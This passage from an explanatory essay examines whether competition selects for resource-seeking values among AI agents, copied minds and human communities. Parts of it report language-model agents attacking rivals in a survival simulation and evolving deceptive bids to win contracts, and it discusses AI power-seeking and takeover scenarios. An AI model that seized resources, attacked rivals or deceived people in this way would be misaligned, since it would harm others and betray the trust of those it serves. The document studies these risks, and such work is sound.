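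| What can prevent it | Scruples, goals that need little, or high risks | Leaks to heirs, resets, or limits on large holdings |

Either route can lead to resource-seeking without the other. Selection cannot act on a single AI system with no rivals or copies, but such a system could still reason that it needs more resources. Conversely, selection can spread resource-seeking through a population of mostly scrupulous agents. Suppose all its members feel as Thorstad does about robbing banks, except for one in 10,000, which takes whatever it can get away with and so increases its resources 2.5 percentage points a year faster. Agents of that type would hold half of all resources after about 370 years. Thorstad's objection therefore weakens the case that a typical agent will seek great power, but it does not show that a population of decent agents will stay decent. Scrupulous agents could still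 prevail if robbers usually got caught, or if other agents refused to trade with them.

Reasoning can also prevent selection. If every agent saw the value of resources and saved equally, selection would have no variation to act on. This assumes that agents with very different values can all adopt the same strategy.

In other cases reasoning helps selection. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to protect its final goals from change, because a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. He thinks that for software that can copy itself, preserving its goals may matter more than the survival of any particular copy. Agents that reasoned this way would lose less of their wealth to successors with other values. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent adopting a new final goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it.

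When both routes operate, selection favours skilled planning and a desire for resources for their own sake. Suppose a skilled planner earns 6% a year and spends a tenth of its income on a project it cares about, so its wealth grows at 5.4%. It grows faster than a less skilled hoarder that earns 5% and spends nothing. But a hoarder with the planner's skill would grow at 6%, and if the two started with equal wealth, the hoarder would have 99 times as much as the planner after about 770 years. A planner that postponed its project could keep pace with the skilled hoarder, but only until it began spending on the project.

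### Language models in a survival simulation

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food. Moving used two units of energy, staying put used one and reproducing used 150. An agent that reached a food source gained 50 units, and one that ran out of energy died. The researchers did not instruct agents to survive, but they did mention in the prompt that agents could share energy or kill others to take theirs.

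In Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to when food was plentiful, and their population grew exponentially. In a harsher test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food. The researchers ran this test with the ordinary prompt and again with an added sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that would soon kill any agent that stepped on it.

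| Model | Attacked, ordinary prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Followed the treasure instruction despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of the ordinary two-agent trials. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had six trials and that one different choice would change its percentage by about 17 points. Masumori and Ikegami describe the results as evidence of genuine survival instincts, but half of the models in the table never attacked, and three of the six followed the treasure instruction every time.

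Masumori and Ikegami's explanation is that human writing is full of reasoning about survival, which models absorb as they learn to predict text. The effect of the "game" sentence on GPT-4o fits this explanation, since one line can change what kind of text a model imitates.

The experiment is not evidence of selection among AI agents. In the two-agent test, reproduction required 150 units and the agents had only 40 between them, so no attacker could reproduce. In the larger populations, parents and offspring ran on the same model, and there were no inherited differences in strategy for selection to act on. Human evolution may well have shaped the texts, but that selection took place among the writers' ancestors.

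It is also weak evidence of instrumental reasoning. The ordinary prompt gave agents no goal that surviving could help them achieve. In the treasure test, an agent that cared only about the treasure would cross the poison if it expected to reach the treasure alive, and would otherwise have no reason to try. A refusal could therefore reflect either a desire to live or doubt about reaching the treasure.

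Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, found that behaviour in a similar world depended heavily on the setting. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacked each other 76 and 85 times in two games where food was fairly easy to get. They never attacked in another game where staying alive took just as few resources, but where agents could reproduce and competed for partners. Most settings had only one run, so chance may explain part of the difference. Pasichnyk calls the model's training a kind of "genetic memory", but offspring inherited only attributes such as strength and speed, and no strategies carried over between games.

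To test for selection, researchers would need to start with agents that have different heritable instructions or weights, and copy those with more resources more often. If acquisitive behaviour then became more common over many generations, selection would be a plausible cause. *Economy of Minds* comes closer to this design, because its wealthier agents more often become the starting point for new ones.

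### Selection by users

Heylighen argues that selection pushes AI away from seeking resources. Natural selection gave organisms a drive to acquire and dominate because they had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI systems for usefulness, which favours systems that please users and adopt their goals. He thinks the more likely problem is sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters its users and confirms their delusions.

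Heylighen also rejects instrumental convergence. He argues that an agent determined to remove every obstacle to its goal would have to consider endless threats, such as termites, floods and software bugs, and how its remedies might interfere with one another, which no computer could finish doing. Language models avoid this problem by choosing plausible next steps, and he expects those steps to reflect the ethical norms of the people who wrote the training texts.

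This is a good argument against a perfect planner, but an agent doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to see that spare money is useful. Human writing contains advice to save, so saving is a plausible next step for a model trained on it. Training on human writing also doesn't reliably produce ethical choices. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused on moral grounds. But in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, GPT-4o killed its neighbour in five of six trials. Killing in a grid world may not carry over to real decisions, but the result shows that a good answer to a moral question doesn't guarantee similar conduct elsewhere.

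The more important reply is that users may want agents that win resources for them. An investor will usually prefer the AI manager that earns more, and a company will prefer the AI negotiator that gets better terms. Even if nobody switched agents, users whose agents earned and reinvested more would hold a growing share of wealth. Heylighen is probably right that users would dismiss an agent they caught keeping the profits. Selection by users may therefore keep humans as the owners as long as they can check the accounts and replace the agent, but it would still favour the most acquisitive users.

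Selection for usefulness might also produce agents that want resources for themselves. Heylighen describes tastes and feelings as stand-ins for natural selection. A liking for sweetness leads animals to nourishing food, but occasionally to sweet fruit that is poisonous. An agent trained to earn money could likewise come to value earning for its own sake. Thorstad cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that such agents are very simple, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. A stronger test would train capable agents to earn money for users, then check whether they stopped once a user said it was enough.

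## Whether agents with other values can copy the winning strategy

The planner in the last section kept pace with the hoarder as long as it postponed its project. If agents with all sorts of aims can do the same, selection may favour expansionist behaviour without favouring expansionist values. Christiano argued for this in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). Suppose an altruist wants to fill the universe with happy people, and an egoist wants to fill it with copies of himself. The altruist would be foolish to start making people happy while the egoist claimed everything within reach, so she would first gather resources as fast as he did, or join others to stop him. Christiano expects selection among agents that think like this to favour patience but no particular long-term aim.

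### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applied the idea to AI. Suppose AI systems with aims that humans reject control 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%. We might hope that humans would then decide what happens to 99% of the universe. This follows if, for any strategy the AI could use, an equally powerful group of humans has a similar strategy that gives them as much *flexible* influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for, which matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. Money is the easiest case, because an AI that serves humans can make the same investments as its rival and put the profits in a different account.

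The name comes from the mathematics of games. In some games, the first player could "steal" any winning strategy the second player had, which proves that the second player has none. Christiano relies on a different result, from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her games, each player chooses an action, the players divide a fixed prize, and their positions are interchangeable. A coalition with 99% of the players can split into 99 groups, each as large as the opposing 1%, and have each group independently follow the opponents' policy. All 100 groups then get the same share on average, so the coalition can expect at least 99% of the prize.

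A minority has no such guarantee. In one of Taylor's examples, every player names a number, and those who named the most popular number split the prize. With 100 numbers to choose from, a majority that secretly agrees on one at random takes at least 99% of the prize on average. Even a majority may get less than its size suggests, because in some games, as a commenter on her post points out, a coalition just short of two-thirds of the players can get no more than half. Copying therefore protects the values of agents who already control most resources, but offers little assurance to agents with rare values.

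The coalition also has to know its opponents' policy. Taylor adds that the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's situation, so an agent must copy a method rather than particular moves. A more serious limitation is that her players are interchangeable, so their values never affect what they can or will do. Under the selection thesis, values do affect this, so the theorem cannot settle the matter.

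### What a copier needs

To copy the winner, an agent must foresee that resources gathered now will serve its aims later and have the self-control not to spend them before then. The planner in the last section lost ground to an equally skilled hoarder by spending even a tenth of its income.

Copying the winning strategy also works only if the race for resources ends. Otherwise, a copier that wants to keep its share can never use any of its resources for its own aims, so those aims make no difference to the world. Hanson accepts this in *On Evolved Values*, where he writes that people who put less into reproduction than their rivals must accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a declining fraction of future behaviour.

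While the agent waits, its resources must keep serving its original aims, despite the losses to heirs and managers described earlier. If even 0.1% of its resources pass each year to managers who have come to value growth for its own sake, only 37% still serve the original aims after a thousand years.

Finally, the resources must still be useful for what the agent wants when it spends them. Someone who wants to relieve the suffering of people alive today cannot do it with money spent in the year 3000. The strategy-stealing assumption therefore applies best to wishes about the distant future, but most people also have many other wishes.

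Christiano considers an AI that has 1% of all resources and devotes all of them to influencing the future, while humans devote only a tenth of theirs. The AI might then end up with 10% of the influence. He treats this as a one-time loss, which a majority might win back by taxing savers. The loss would happen only once if people put a tenth of their wealth into a fund that never paid out, since the fund would grow as fast as the AI's holdings. But if everyone earned 5% a year and people spent nine-tenths of that income, their wealth would grow at only 0.5% while the AI's grew at 5%. The AI would hold half of everything after about a century and 99% after two.

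### Locusts and the limits of bargaining

Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that he thinks writers on competition often confuse. The first is negative-sum competition, in which all the participants end up worse off than under some available alternative. For example, two countries might each spend 30% of their income on weapons when both would be just as safe at 10%. Both would gain from a treaty, so the difficulty is making and keeping credible promises. Carlsmith is optimistic that agents will avoid many such losses, partly because better technology may make commitments easier.

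The other problem is a failure of strategy-stealing, where some agents have an advantage because of what they value. Coordination may not help here, because one side may like the result. Carlsmith's main example is the locust, which wants growth for its own sake. An AI that wants to make paperclips has a use for the galaxies it takes, so it would agree with its rivals not to waste them in a race. A locust would burn a whole galaxy without regret to reach the next one 1% faster.

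To persuade a rival to give something up, you have to offer it something it prefers. A locust cares only about growing and consuming, so it would use anything it accepted in exchange to do more of what you wanted to stop. If it agreed to spare ten stars, it would want the means to burn at least as much elsewhere. A trade might save a star that its neighbours particularly loved, but it wouldn't reduce the total burned. Setting an example of restraint wouldn't help either, because the locust doesn't regard mutual restraint as a gain.

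Force might still work, since a locust that expected to lose a war would have good reason to avoid one. Christiano notes that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad instead of doing it too. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a lot of such prevention, including bans on creating agents with locust-like values, though the amount of control involved frightens him.

When an audience member asked whether the assumption generally fails in favour of bad values, Carlsmith conceded that he could choose whichever rival made his case. It would be surprising if no possible value system had an advantage over good ones, but a real contest might never include the most dangerous rivals. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) makes a similar point about AI. If developers drew equally intelligent agents at random from all possible designs and made them compete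 under Malthusian conditions, ruthless strategies would probably win. But because of computing costs and the influence of earlier choices, developers will probably try only a tiny fraction of those designs, and the first superintelligence will most likely be a recognisable descendant of current models.

This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon build a complete locust, but one could also develop gradually. Carlsmith expects steady pressure in that direction, because an agent that comes to value growth slightly more for its own sake may gain slightly on its rivals. But he doubts that competitiveness forms a single scale, so it is uncertain whether this pressure would eventually produce a complete locust. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. And if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, selection may never produce a lasting winner.

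### Handicaps that cost something once

Carlsmith also lists several more ordinary ways that values might handicap their holders. In the long run, whether a handicap compounds matters more than its size. If an agent starts as wealthy as its rival and loses a fifth of its wealth once, it holds 44% of their combined wealth from then on. If its annual growth rate is instead 0.2 percentage points lower than its rival's, it is only 18% poorer than the rival after a century, but its share of their combined wealth falls to 12% after 1,000 years and 1% after 2,300.

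Agents with good values may have to protect people, who are fragile. In Christiano's example, an AI that cares only about paperclips threatens to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that humans rely on. Humans could not make exactly the same threat, but machines depend on complex infrastructure that may be just as vulnerable.

Ordinary spending on protection acts like a one-time loss of wealth if it stays constant while wealth grows. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year, and one of them spends a tenth of its initial income on protection every year. That spending soon becomes trivial relative to its income, and its wealth settles at 90% of its rival's. Extortion and plagues are more dangerous. A rival can raise its extortion demands as its victim gets richer, so the losses compound, and a successful plague would end the contest.

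Agents that stop to reflect may lose to hastier ones, even if the hasty ones make mistakes by their own standards. A commenter on *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* suggests that a race to launch space probes could put people who want to think first at a disadvantage. If wealth grows by 5% a year, a ten-year pause leaves an agent with 39% less than it would have had; at 50% a year, the loss is 98%. After the pause, the agent grows as fast as anyone else, so the percentage gap stops widening. The pause could still be decisive if others claimed all the free territory in the meantime.

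The losses from repeated pauses compound. An agent that stands still for one year in ten gives up a tenth of its average growth rate, or half a percentage point at 5%. Flexible influence is supposed to make pauses unnecessary by letting people gather resources first and decide what they want later, which works only if they can gather the resources without making irreversible choices about how to use them. Haste also slows long-run growth, because the rare disasters it risks lower average logarithmic growth.

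### Handicaps that compound

Moral constraints are a handicap if a rival profits from lying, cheating or stealing, and the handicap compounds if the rival can keep doing it. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models that competed for contracts. Each bidder had accurate information about its own abilities and costs, but GPT-4o, playing the client, chose a winner from the bidders' public statements alone. After one session, each bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

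When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's success rate rose from 6% to 48% after the rewriting, and the fraction of its turns that contained a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did well when guided towards honesty, winning every contract. But honest strategies worked less reliably in new situations. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, the Qwen model won 67% of the time with a strategy it had developed under guidance towards honesty, and every time with one developed under guidance towards deception.

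The experiment is weak evidence that liars would win in the long run. Clients never found out whether a winner could do the job, so honest bidders could not build a reputation. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. More lying also did not always help. Before any rewriting, explicit permission to deceive made every model's single bids more deceptive but hardly changed how often they won.

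*Tapes Together Strong* (2026) found a different result among self-copying computer programs that could steal energy from one another. Stealing always gave the thief more energy immediately, but some of the stolen energy was lost. Stealing was still limited when the programs had to evolve how they copied themselves as well as how they treated others, and the lost energy alone did not explain this. Programs that stole heavily could get stuck in evolutionary dead ends. Whether honesty is a lasting handicap probably depends on the penalties for dishonesty. If a cheat earns half a percentage point a year more than honest rivals, but the authorities catch him once a century and take 40% of his wealth, he gains nothing in the long run.

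The most competitive strategy may also be harmful in itself. Suppose a state could grow one percentage point a year faster by using forced labour. If it refuses throughout a fifty-year rivalry, it ends up with 39% less than it could have had. That percentage stops growing when the rivalry ends. If the rivalry never ends and the rival uses forced labour, the state's share of their combined wealth shrinks towards zero. The state could keep its share by copying the rival, but it would then cause the harm it wanted to avoid.

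Carlsmith warns that the success of liberal societies over the past hundred years is a small sample for judging which political systems compete best. Under some conditions, states may be able to compete without sacrificing their citizens. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a talk by Liam Patell, from the research organisation GovAI, who used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition can reach a stable outcome that preserves citizens' welfare. His example involves only two competing states, so it may not reassure anyone who expects many.

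Some agents might not care what their successors value, and so spend nothing on checking them. If everyone earns 5% a year and a careful agent spends 2% of its income on checks, it grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than a careless one. The gap compounds, but takes millennia to become decisive. The careless agent's faster growth may not serve its original values, since its successors could come to want anything. If the lack of checks lets 0.2% of its resources drift to other aims each year, its original values lose more resources to drift than the agent saves by skipping the checks.

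Persuasion can give some values an advantage that others cannot copy. Christiano suggests that people might find it easier to convert others to a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, than to a subtle one. How far the simple ideology spreads depends on how people convert. If 1% of the subtle ideology's followers switch each year and 0.5% of the simple one's followers switch the other way, the simple ideology levels off at two-thirds of the population. If people instead switch only after meeting followers of the other ideology, and the simple one converts more people per meeting, its advantage compounds until almost everyone holds it. People could avoid this by talking to others only under controlled conditions, but Christiano thinks they may not be willing to accept that restriction.

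### When means become ends

If far-sighted agents can copy any strategy, it is puzzling that so many successful creatures and organisations seem to like growth for its own sake. Christiano suggests that evolution could not produce creatures that reason from distant goals back to present actions, so it produced animals with drives that lead them to multiply and acquire resources without planning to. He thinks human organisations are similar. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others find it hard to expand as a means to something else without compromising their values. A famine charity, for instance, may struggle to justify investing a donation while people are starving.

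Reasoning takes effort and sometimes goes wrong. Suppose two firms earn 5% on their capital, and one reinvests everything because its directors enjoy expansion. The other reinvests only after working out whether expansion serves its mission, which costs 2% of its income, and in one year out of ten it mistakenly spends half its income. On average it gives up 7% of its income, or 0.35 percentage points of growth. If the firms start level, the second firm's share of their combined wealth falls to 1% after about 1,300 years. Better reasoning would nearly close the gap in growth. If the second firm made no mistakes and its reasoning cost 0.1% of its income, its share would take more than 90,000 years to fall that far.

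A taste for expansion can also lead a firm to expand when it shouldn't. If the eager firm overreaches once every 25 years and loses a tenth of its capital each time, its average growth falls by 0.42 percentage points a year, which is more than the other firm loses through thinking and mistakes. Better reasoning should therefore remove most of the advantage of short-sighted expanders, and may reverse it. Reasoning gives no edge over a locust that reasons equally well, because it would avoid overreaching too.

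Christiano expects that once machines can expand for purely instrumental reasons, selection will stop favoring particular values. He argues that a competitor unable to reason about the future could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. A commenter on his post replies that any planners with stable values that humans can build in the near future may be too inefficient to survive competition with other designs. The commenter adds that many AI researchers prefer to build systems from a mixture of heuristics. If such systems take over before planners with stable values become competitive, later improvements in reasoning may come too late to preserve today's values.

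Some values also cannot be separated from behaviour. Another commenter on *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* points out that "values" can mean goals unrelated to survival, or the strategies by which a culture or an animal survives and spreads. An agent with a goal such as making paperclips can adopt a rival's methods and keep its goal. But a community that values a weekly day of rest cannot work through it for a thousand years and rest later, because the weekly practice is what it values.

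## Cheap copying of minds and the return of subsistence wages

A community can keep a weekly day of rest only while its members earn more than they need to live. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that the poor could never earn that much for long. As Bostrom (2009) summarises the argument, when their condition improved, more of their children survived, and population outgrew the food supply until starvation brought most incomes back to subsistence. For example, if a better plough doubles the harvest from a fixed area of land and the population then grows by 1% a year, after 70 years there are twice as many people, each with as little food as before.

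Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes wages in the past as roughly at subsistence level, with most people earning just enough to survive and raise two children to adulthood. This ended because output began to grow faster than population, and birth rates then fell in the countries that had become rich.

Hanson thinks the escape is temporary. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), he argues that physical limits must eventually nearly stop income growth, while groups that want many children can keep growing until income per person is close to subsistence. He calls the present a "dream time" because wealth lets people live long and well while acting on false beliefs, or on values that leave them few descendants. He expects our distant descendants to be poor but basically happy.

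A reader of the post objects that whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction where it causes problems, and that creatures elsewhere may have little wish to reproduce. This is a good objection for any place with a lasting government. Hanson also makes an exception for strong central controls, so he and the reader mostly disagree about how common such controls will be.

### The lawyer who copies herself

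Among humans, a return to subsistence wages would take centuries. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) considers workers who could reproduce as fast as factories could build computers. These workers are "uploads", computer models of particular human brains that behave as the originals would.

One of them is a contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. An investor offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without her possessions, spouse or job. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even start out owing money for its hardware.

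A lawyer who reasons like this will keep agreeing to be copied until wages fall to the lowest she would accept. Hanson concludes that a few such lawyers, as long as there were too many to collude, would push the wage for contract law down to about the lowest that any of them would accept. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those still practising would be copies of one person. The same would happen in other trades, because copies could borrow money to learn them.

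The expansion might stop early if hardly any capable uploads thought such poor lives worth creating. Otherwise it would continue until wages fell to subsistence, the level at which a worker given any less would produce too little to cover even its reduced cost. Hanson doubts that reluctance would keep wages up for long, because the uploads who accept the lowest wages would make most of the copies.

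By 2016 he had expanded the scenario into a book, in which the economy of copies might double about every month. He told Gizmodo that the wage would equal the cost of hardware for one copy, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive candidates to compete for the work. Training soon adds very little. If it costs $1 million and 1,000 copies each work 10,000 hours, it adds ten cents an hour.

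Hanson assumed that brain models would arrive before human-level AI. Language models came first, but the argument requires only capable workers that someone can copy cheaply. Bostrom applies it to machine substitutes of any kind. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, human wages fall to about the price of the substitute if no single agent controls the world, cheap substitutes arrive quickly, regulation is light and property rights are strong. That price may be below what a human needs to live.

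Machines have so far tended to raise wages by making workers more productive. In Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages rise with computer productivity while computers do only a few jobs, but can fall rapidly once computers do most of them.

### From $50 to $1 an hour

Suppose workers earn $50 an hour, and a copy that can do any of their jobs costs $1 an hour to run. If the stock of capital stays fixed and earns a third of output, the wage is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of workers, so it halves when the workforce grows eightfold. For the wage to fall from $50 to $1, the workforce must grow by a factor of 50³, or 125,000, which takes about 17 doublings.

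At one doubling a month, wages fall to $1 an hour after 17 months. A human population that doubled every 25 years would need more than 400 years for the same fall. A person who needs $5 an hour to live would earn too little after about ten months, well before the copies did, because a thousandfold increase in workers is enough to cut wages tenfold.

These figures apply if the whole workforce doubles every month from the start. If copies begin as one worker in a million, they take about 20 months to match the number of humans, and wages fall to $1 after about three years.

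The assumption about capital matters more. If capital doubled every two months while the workforce doubled every month, wages would take 34 months to reach $1. If capital doubled as fast as the workforce, wages would not fall until land, energy or another input that can't be copied ran short. If cheaper hardware cut the cost of running a copy to ten cents an hour, wages could fall for another ten months.

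### What AI agents cost in 2026

Estimates of what current AI agents cost vary widely. In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* compared the cost of having agents do an hour of human work with a software engineer's rate of $120 an hour. The agents' cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4, on tasks of the length it did most cheaply, to $350 for OpenAI's o3, on the longest tasks it could finish half the time. Some of the OpenAI prices were estimates, which Ord suspected were several times too high.

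OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each, so the average was at least $940. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day, which means an hour of agent running time cost at least $38. In November OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day, twice the $1,200 a day that an engineer at $150 an hour costs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for top researchers.

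If $38 were the running cost in the example above, copying would stop once the workforce had grown 2.3-fold, and wages would settle at $38. But list prices may include a profit for the developer, and an agent may do more or less in an hour than a person.

METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, proposes comparing what people and AI models achieve on the same budget. It tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each 1% gain takes people about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR gave six AI models the record-holding program from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. According to The Decoder, the budget above which people were better value ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model.

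Agents that are cheaper for small budgets but worse for large ones cannot yet replace the engineers, however many copies a company runs. OpenAI's data support this, since over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention. But the gap is closing. Udinmwen reports that by November agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. This looks like the early phase of Hanson's growth model, in which machines still raise the value of the people who work with them.

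### What copying selects for

At first, copying would favour capable people who value being alive even when life is hard and who will work for very little pay. Hanson expects the values of the few most extreme early uploads to spread quickly, because a copy resembles its original far more closely than a child resembles its parents.

He expects selection over many rounds of copying to favour whatever earns a lineage the highest long-term return on its money, which is different from wanting as many copies as possible. Suppose one family copies for pleasure and keeps twice as many copies per dollar of wealth as a family that copies only for profit. As a result, the first family's wealth grows by 5% a year, while the second's grows by 10%. If they start equally rich, the first family has more copies for about 15 years and fewer after that.

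The same pressure removes spending on anything, including rest and music, beyond what makes a worker more productive. If copies earn 5% more than they cost to run, and the hardware for a new copy costs as much as a year's running costs, a worker that saves the margin can buy a copy after 20 years. If its copies do the same, the lineage doubles every 20 years, while a worker that spends the margin on music remains one worker. Hanson thinks the wish for children would be among the hardest desires to change, although children would be a poor investment when an adult copy could start work at once.

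Attitudes to death would probably change too. A copy might try a project that would pay well if it succeeded but will most likely fail. If it fails, nobody will pay for the copy's hardware, and the copy will stop running. Hanson expects selection to favour workers who see this as little worse than forgetting what happened at a party, since losing one copy barely harms the lineage.

Assadi suggests that competition could make digital minds concentrate better and commit more to their work, and also make them either enjoy it more or fear underperforming more. An employer who looked only at output could not tell the joy from the fear.

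### Copies or owners as the selectors

The lawyer in Hanson's example decides whether to copy herself. Investors would still influence who gets copied, because they would prefer to lend to capable people with extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay. Hanson also warns that someone might alter uploads with the equivalent of drugs or torture, restarting each experiment from the same point. He thinks ordinary human variety would make this unnecessary.

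In a mailing-list message from 2000, Hanson argued that most early uploads would be corporate projects, because running them would become profitable well before most individuals could afford to upload themselves without destroying their brains. Today's AI models fit that description better than the lawyer does, because a company decides how many copies to run, whether or not the model would consider its copies' lives worth living. Selection then favours models that are useful and cheap to run. *Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group, notes that AI minds might live much like slaves and that selection might make them like it.

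Ownership also determines whose values gain from copying. Copies that owned themselves could decide how to use their earnings, but copies owned by a company would work for someone else's purposes, like Carlsmith's security guard.

### Who keeps the gains

In the wage example, total output rises 2,500-fold while wages fall from $50 an hour to $1. Capital still receives a third of output, so its income per original worker rises from $25 an hour to $62,500. Someone who lost the $50 wage but owned a thousandth of the average holding would receive $62.50 an hour. In 1994 Hanson advised existing people to diversify into shares and property before this happened, so that they could stop working and still get richer.

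The economist Bryan Caplan writes on Econlib that he and Hanson nearly agree that humans would live well above subsistence, while far more numerous machines would earn only enough to keep running. Much of the dispute over subsistence is therefore about whether to describe the typical human or the typical mind. But people without capital would have neither a living wage nor an income from the machines, and very few people may own capital.

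Limits on copying would change both the wage and who gains. The table applies four cases to the example and gives hourly incomes per original worker.

| Limit on copying | Wage | Workers per original worker | Capital income | Other income above running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 | 125,000 | $62,500 | None |
| One company licenses every copy | $1.50 | 37,000 | $27,800 | $18,500 to the company |
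| Tax of $1 an hour on each copy | $2 | 15,600 | $15,600 | $15,600 to the government |
| Law caps the workforce at eight times its old size | $25 | 8 | $100 | $168 to the copies or their owners |

Hanson expected some families of copies to centralise decisions about copying, so that they could charge more than their running costs and recover what they had spent on training. This would do little for human workers. In the table, even a monopolist would maximise profit by charging $1.50 an hour, because each 1% rise in price loses about 3% of the hours sold. Competing developers would push the price lower, and thieves could too, since Hanson warns that one stolen copy could become millions.

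A strict cap on copying keeps wages high but gives up nearly all the new output. Hanson prefers a tax to a ban, with the proceeds going to those who would otherwise lose. He notes that the tax, counted per copy, would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. Like a tax on capital, it would have to cover most of the world to work.

Existing owners stay rich only if newcomers have no claim on their wealth. According to the reading group, Bostrom expects population to grow to the limit of resources if each new mind receives a share of a common pool, but thinks this can be avoided if parents must provide for their own offspring. Suppose a government divides a fixed sum equally among all minds, and a family that makes up 1% of them doubles every month while the number of other minds stays constant. After seven months, the family receives more than half the money. *Sharing the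 World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers a further difficulty, which is that some digital minds might have much stronger moral claims to resources than any human.

Making parents pay protects existing fortunes only while the law stays the same, and minds that could vote might change the law by buying more copies of themselves to add votes. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* expects people to respond by denying that virtual minds are persons, which would protect that wealth by leaving most of the world's workers without a vote.

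## High-fertility religious communities

A few human communities grow quickly enough for demographers to measure selection on values as it happens. The best documented are the Amish (North American Christians who restrict modern technology) and Israel's Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews). Both encourage large families and live somewhat apart from the surrounding society, and most of their children stay in the community as adults.

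According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), there were 421,200 Amish in June 2026, and their number doubles about every 20 years. The college's counts since 2017 imply a doubling time of 22 years. The latest year's growth of 2.5% would imply 28 years, but a single year's estimate is a weak guide.

Estimates of the Haredi population's size and growth depend on how researchers decide who is Haredi. In *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, Regev and Miletzky (2026) identify Haredim by applying an algorithm to government records. In *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, Cahaner and Malach (2025) estimate a larger and faster-growing population.

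| | Amish | Haredim (Regev and Miletzky) | Haredim (Cahaner and Malach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 421,200 | 1.31 million | 1.45 million |
| Births per woman | Five or more children per family | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Yearly growth | 3.2% (average since 2017) | 3.45% | 4.2% |
| Doubling time | 20–22 years | 20 years | 17 years |
| Children who stay | 85% or more | 86.5% | No figure |

The growth of any such community is

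growth = births − deaths − leavers + converts.

Among the Haredim, births exceed deaths by 3.85% of the population a year, and net departures reduce this growth to 3.45%. The Haredim gain more converts than the Amish, who gain very few. Only 1.5% of other young Jews become Haredi, but they outnumber young Haredim by about three to one, so joiners replace roughly a third of those who leave. As the Haredi share of Israel's Jews grows, there will be more members to lose and relatively fewer outsiders to attract. If all these rates stayed the same indefinitely, that share would level off at around three-quarters.

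### Kaufmann's argument

In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?*, the political scientist Eric Kaufmann (2010) bases a much broader forecast on groups like these. He calls them "endogenous growth sects" because they grow mainly by having children and keeping them in the faith. His examples also include Mormons, Laestadian Lutherans in northern Europe and the Quiverfull movement among American Protestants.

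Kaufmann argues that before modern medicine and reliable contraception, many children died young and devout and secular couples both had large families, so their values made little difference to population growth. Once couples could choose how many children to have, secular people had too few to replace themselves, while the strictly religious went on having many. Moderate believers also have more children than secular people, but are worse at passing on their faith. Fundamentalists warn their children against secular life, and the strictest groups also separate them from it. Kaufmann therefore expects moderate religion to shrink and strict religion to gain share. He predicted that demography would reverse the decline of religion in European societies sometime between 2020 and 2070.

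Kaufmann thinks the advantage of high fertility depends on circumstances. It would be greatest, he thinks, where there was empty space to fill, as after a nuclear war or on newly settled planets. He argues that strict groups now benefit from liberal tolerance and low secular birth rates, and that persecution could abruptly end their growth. He also considers a steady state in which people leaving religion exactly offset its higher birth rate. The largest fundamentalist groups have only a modest fertility advantage, so a small rise in departures would be enough to cancel it.

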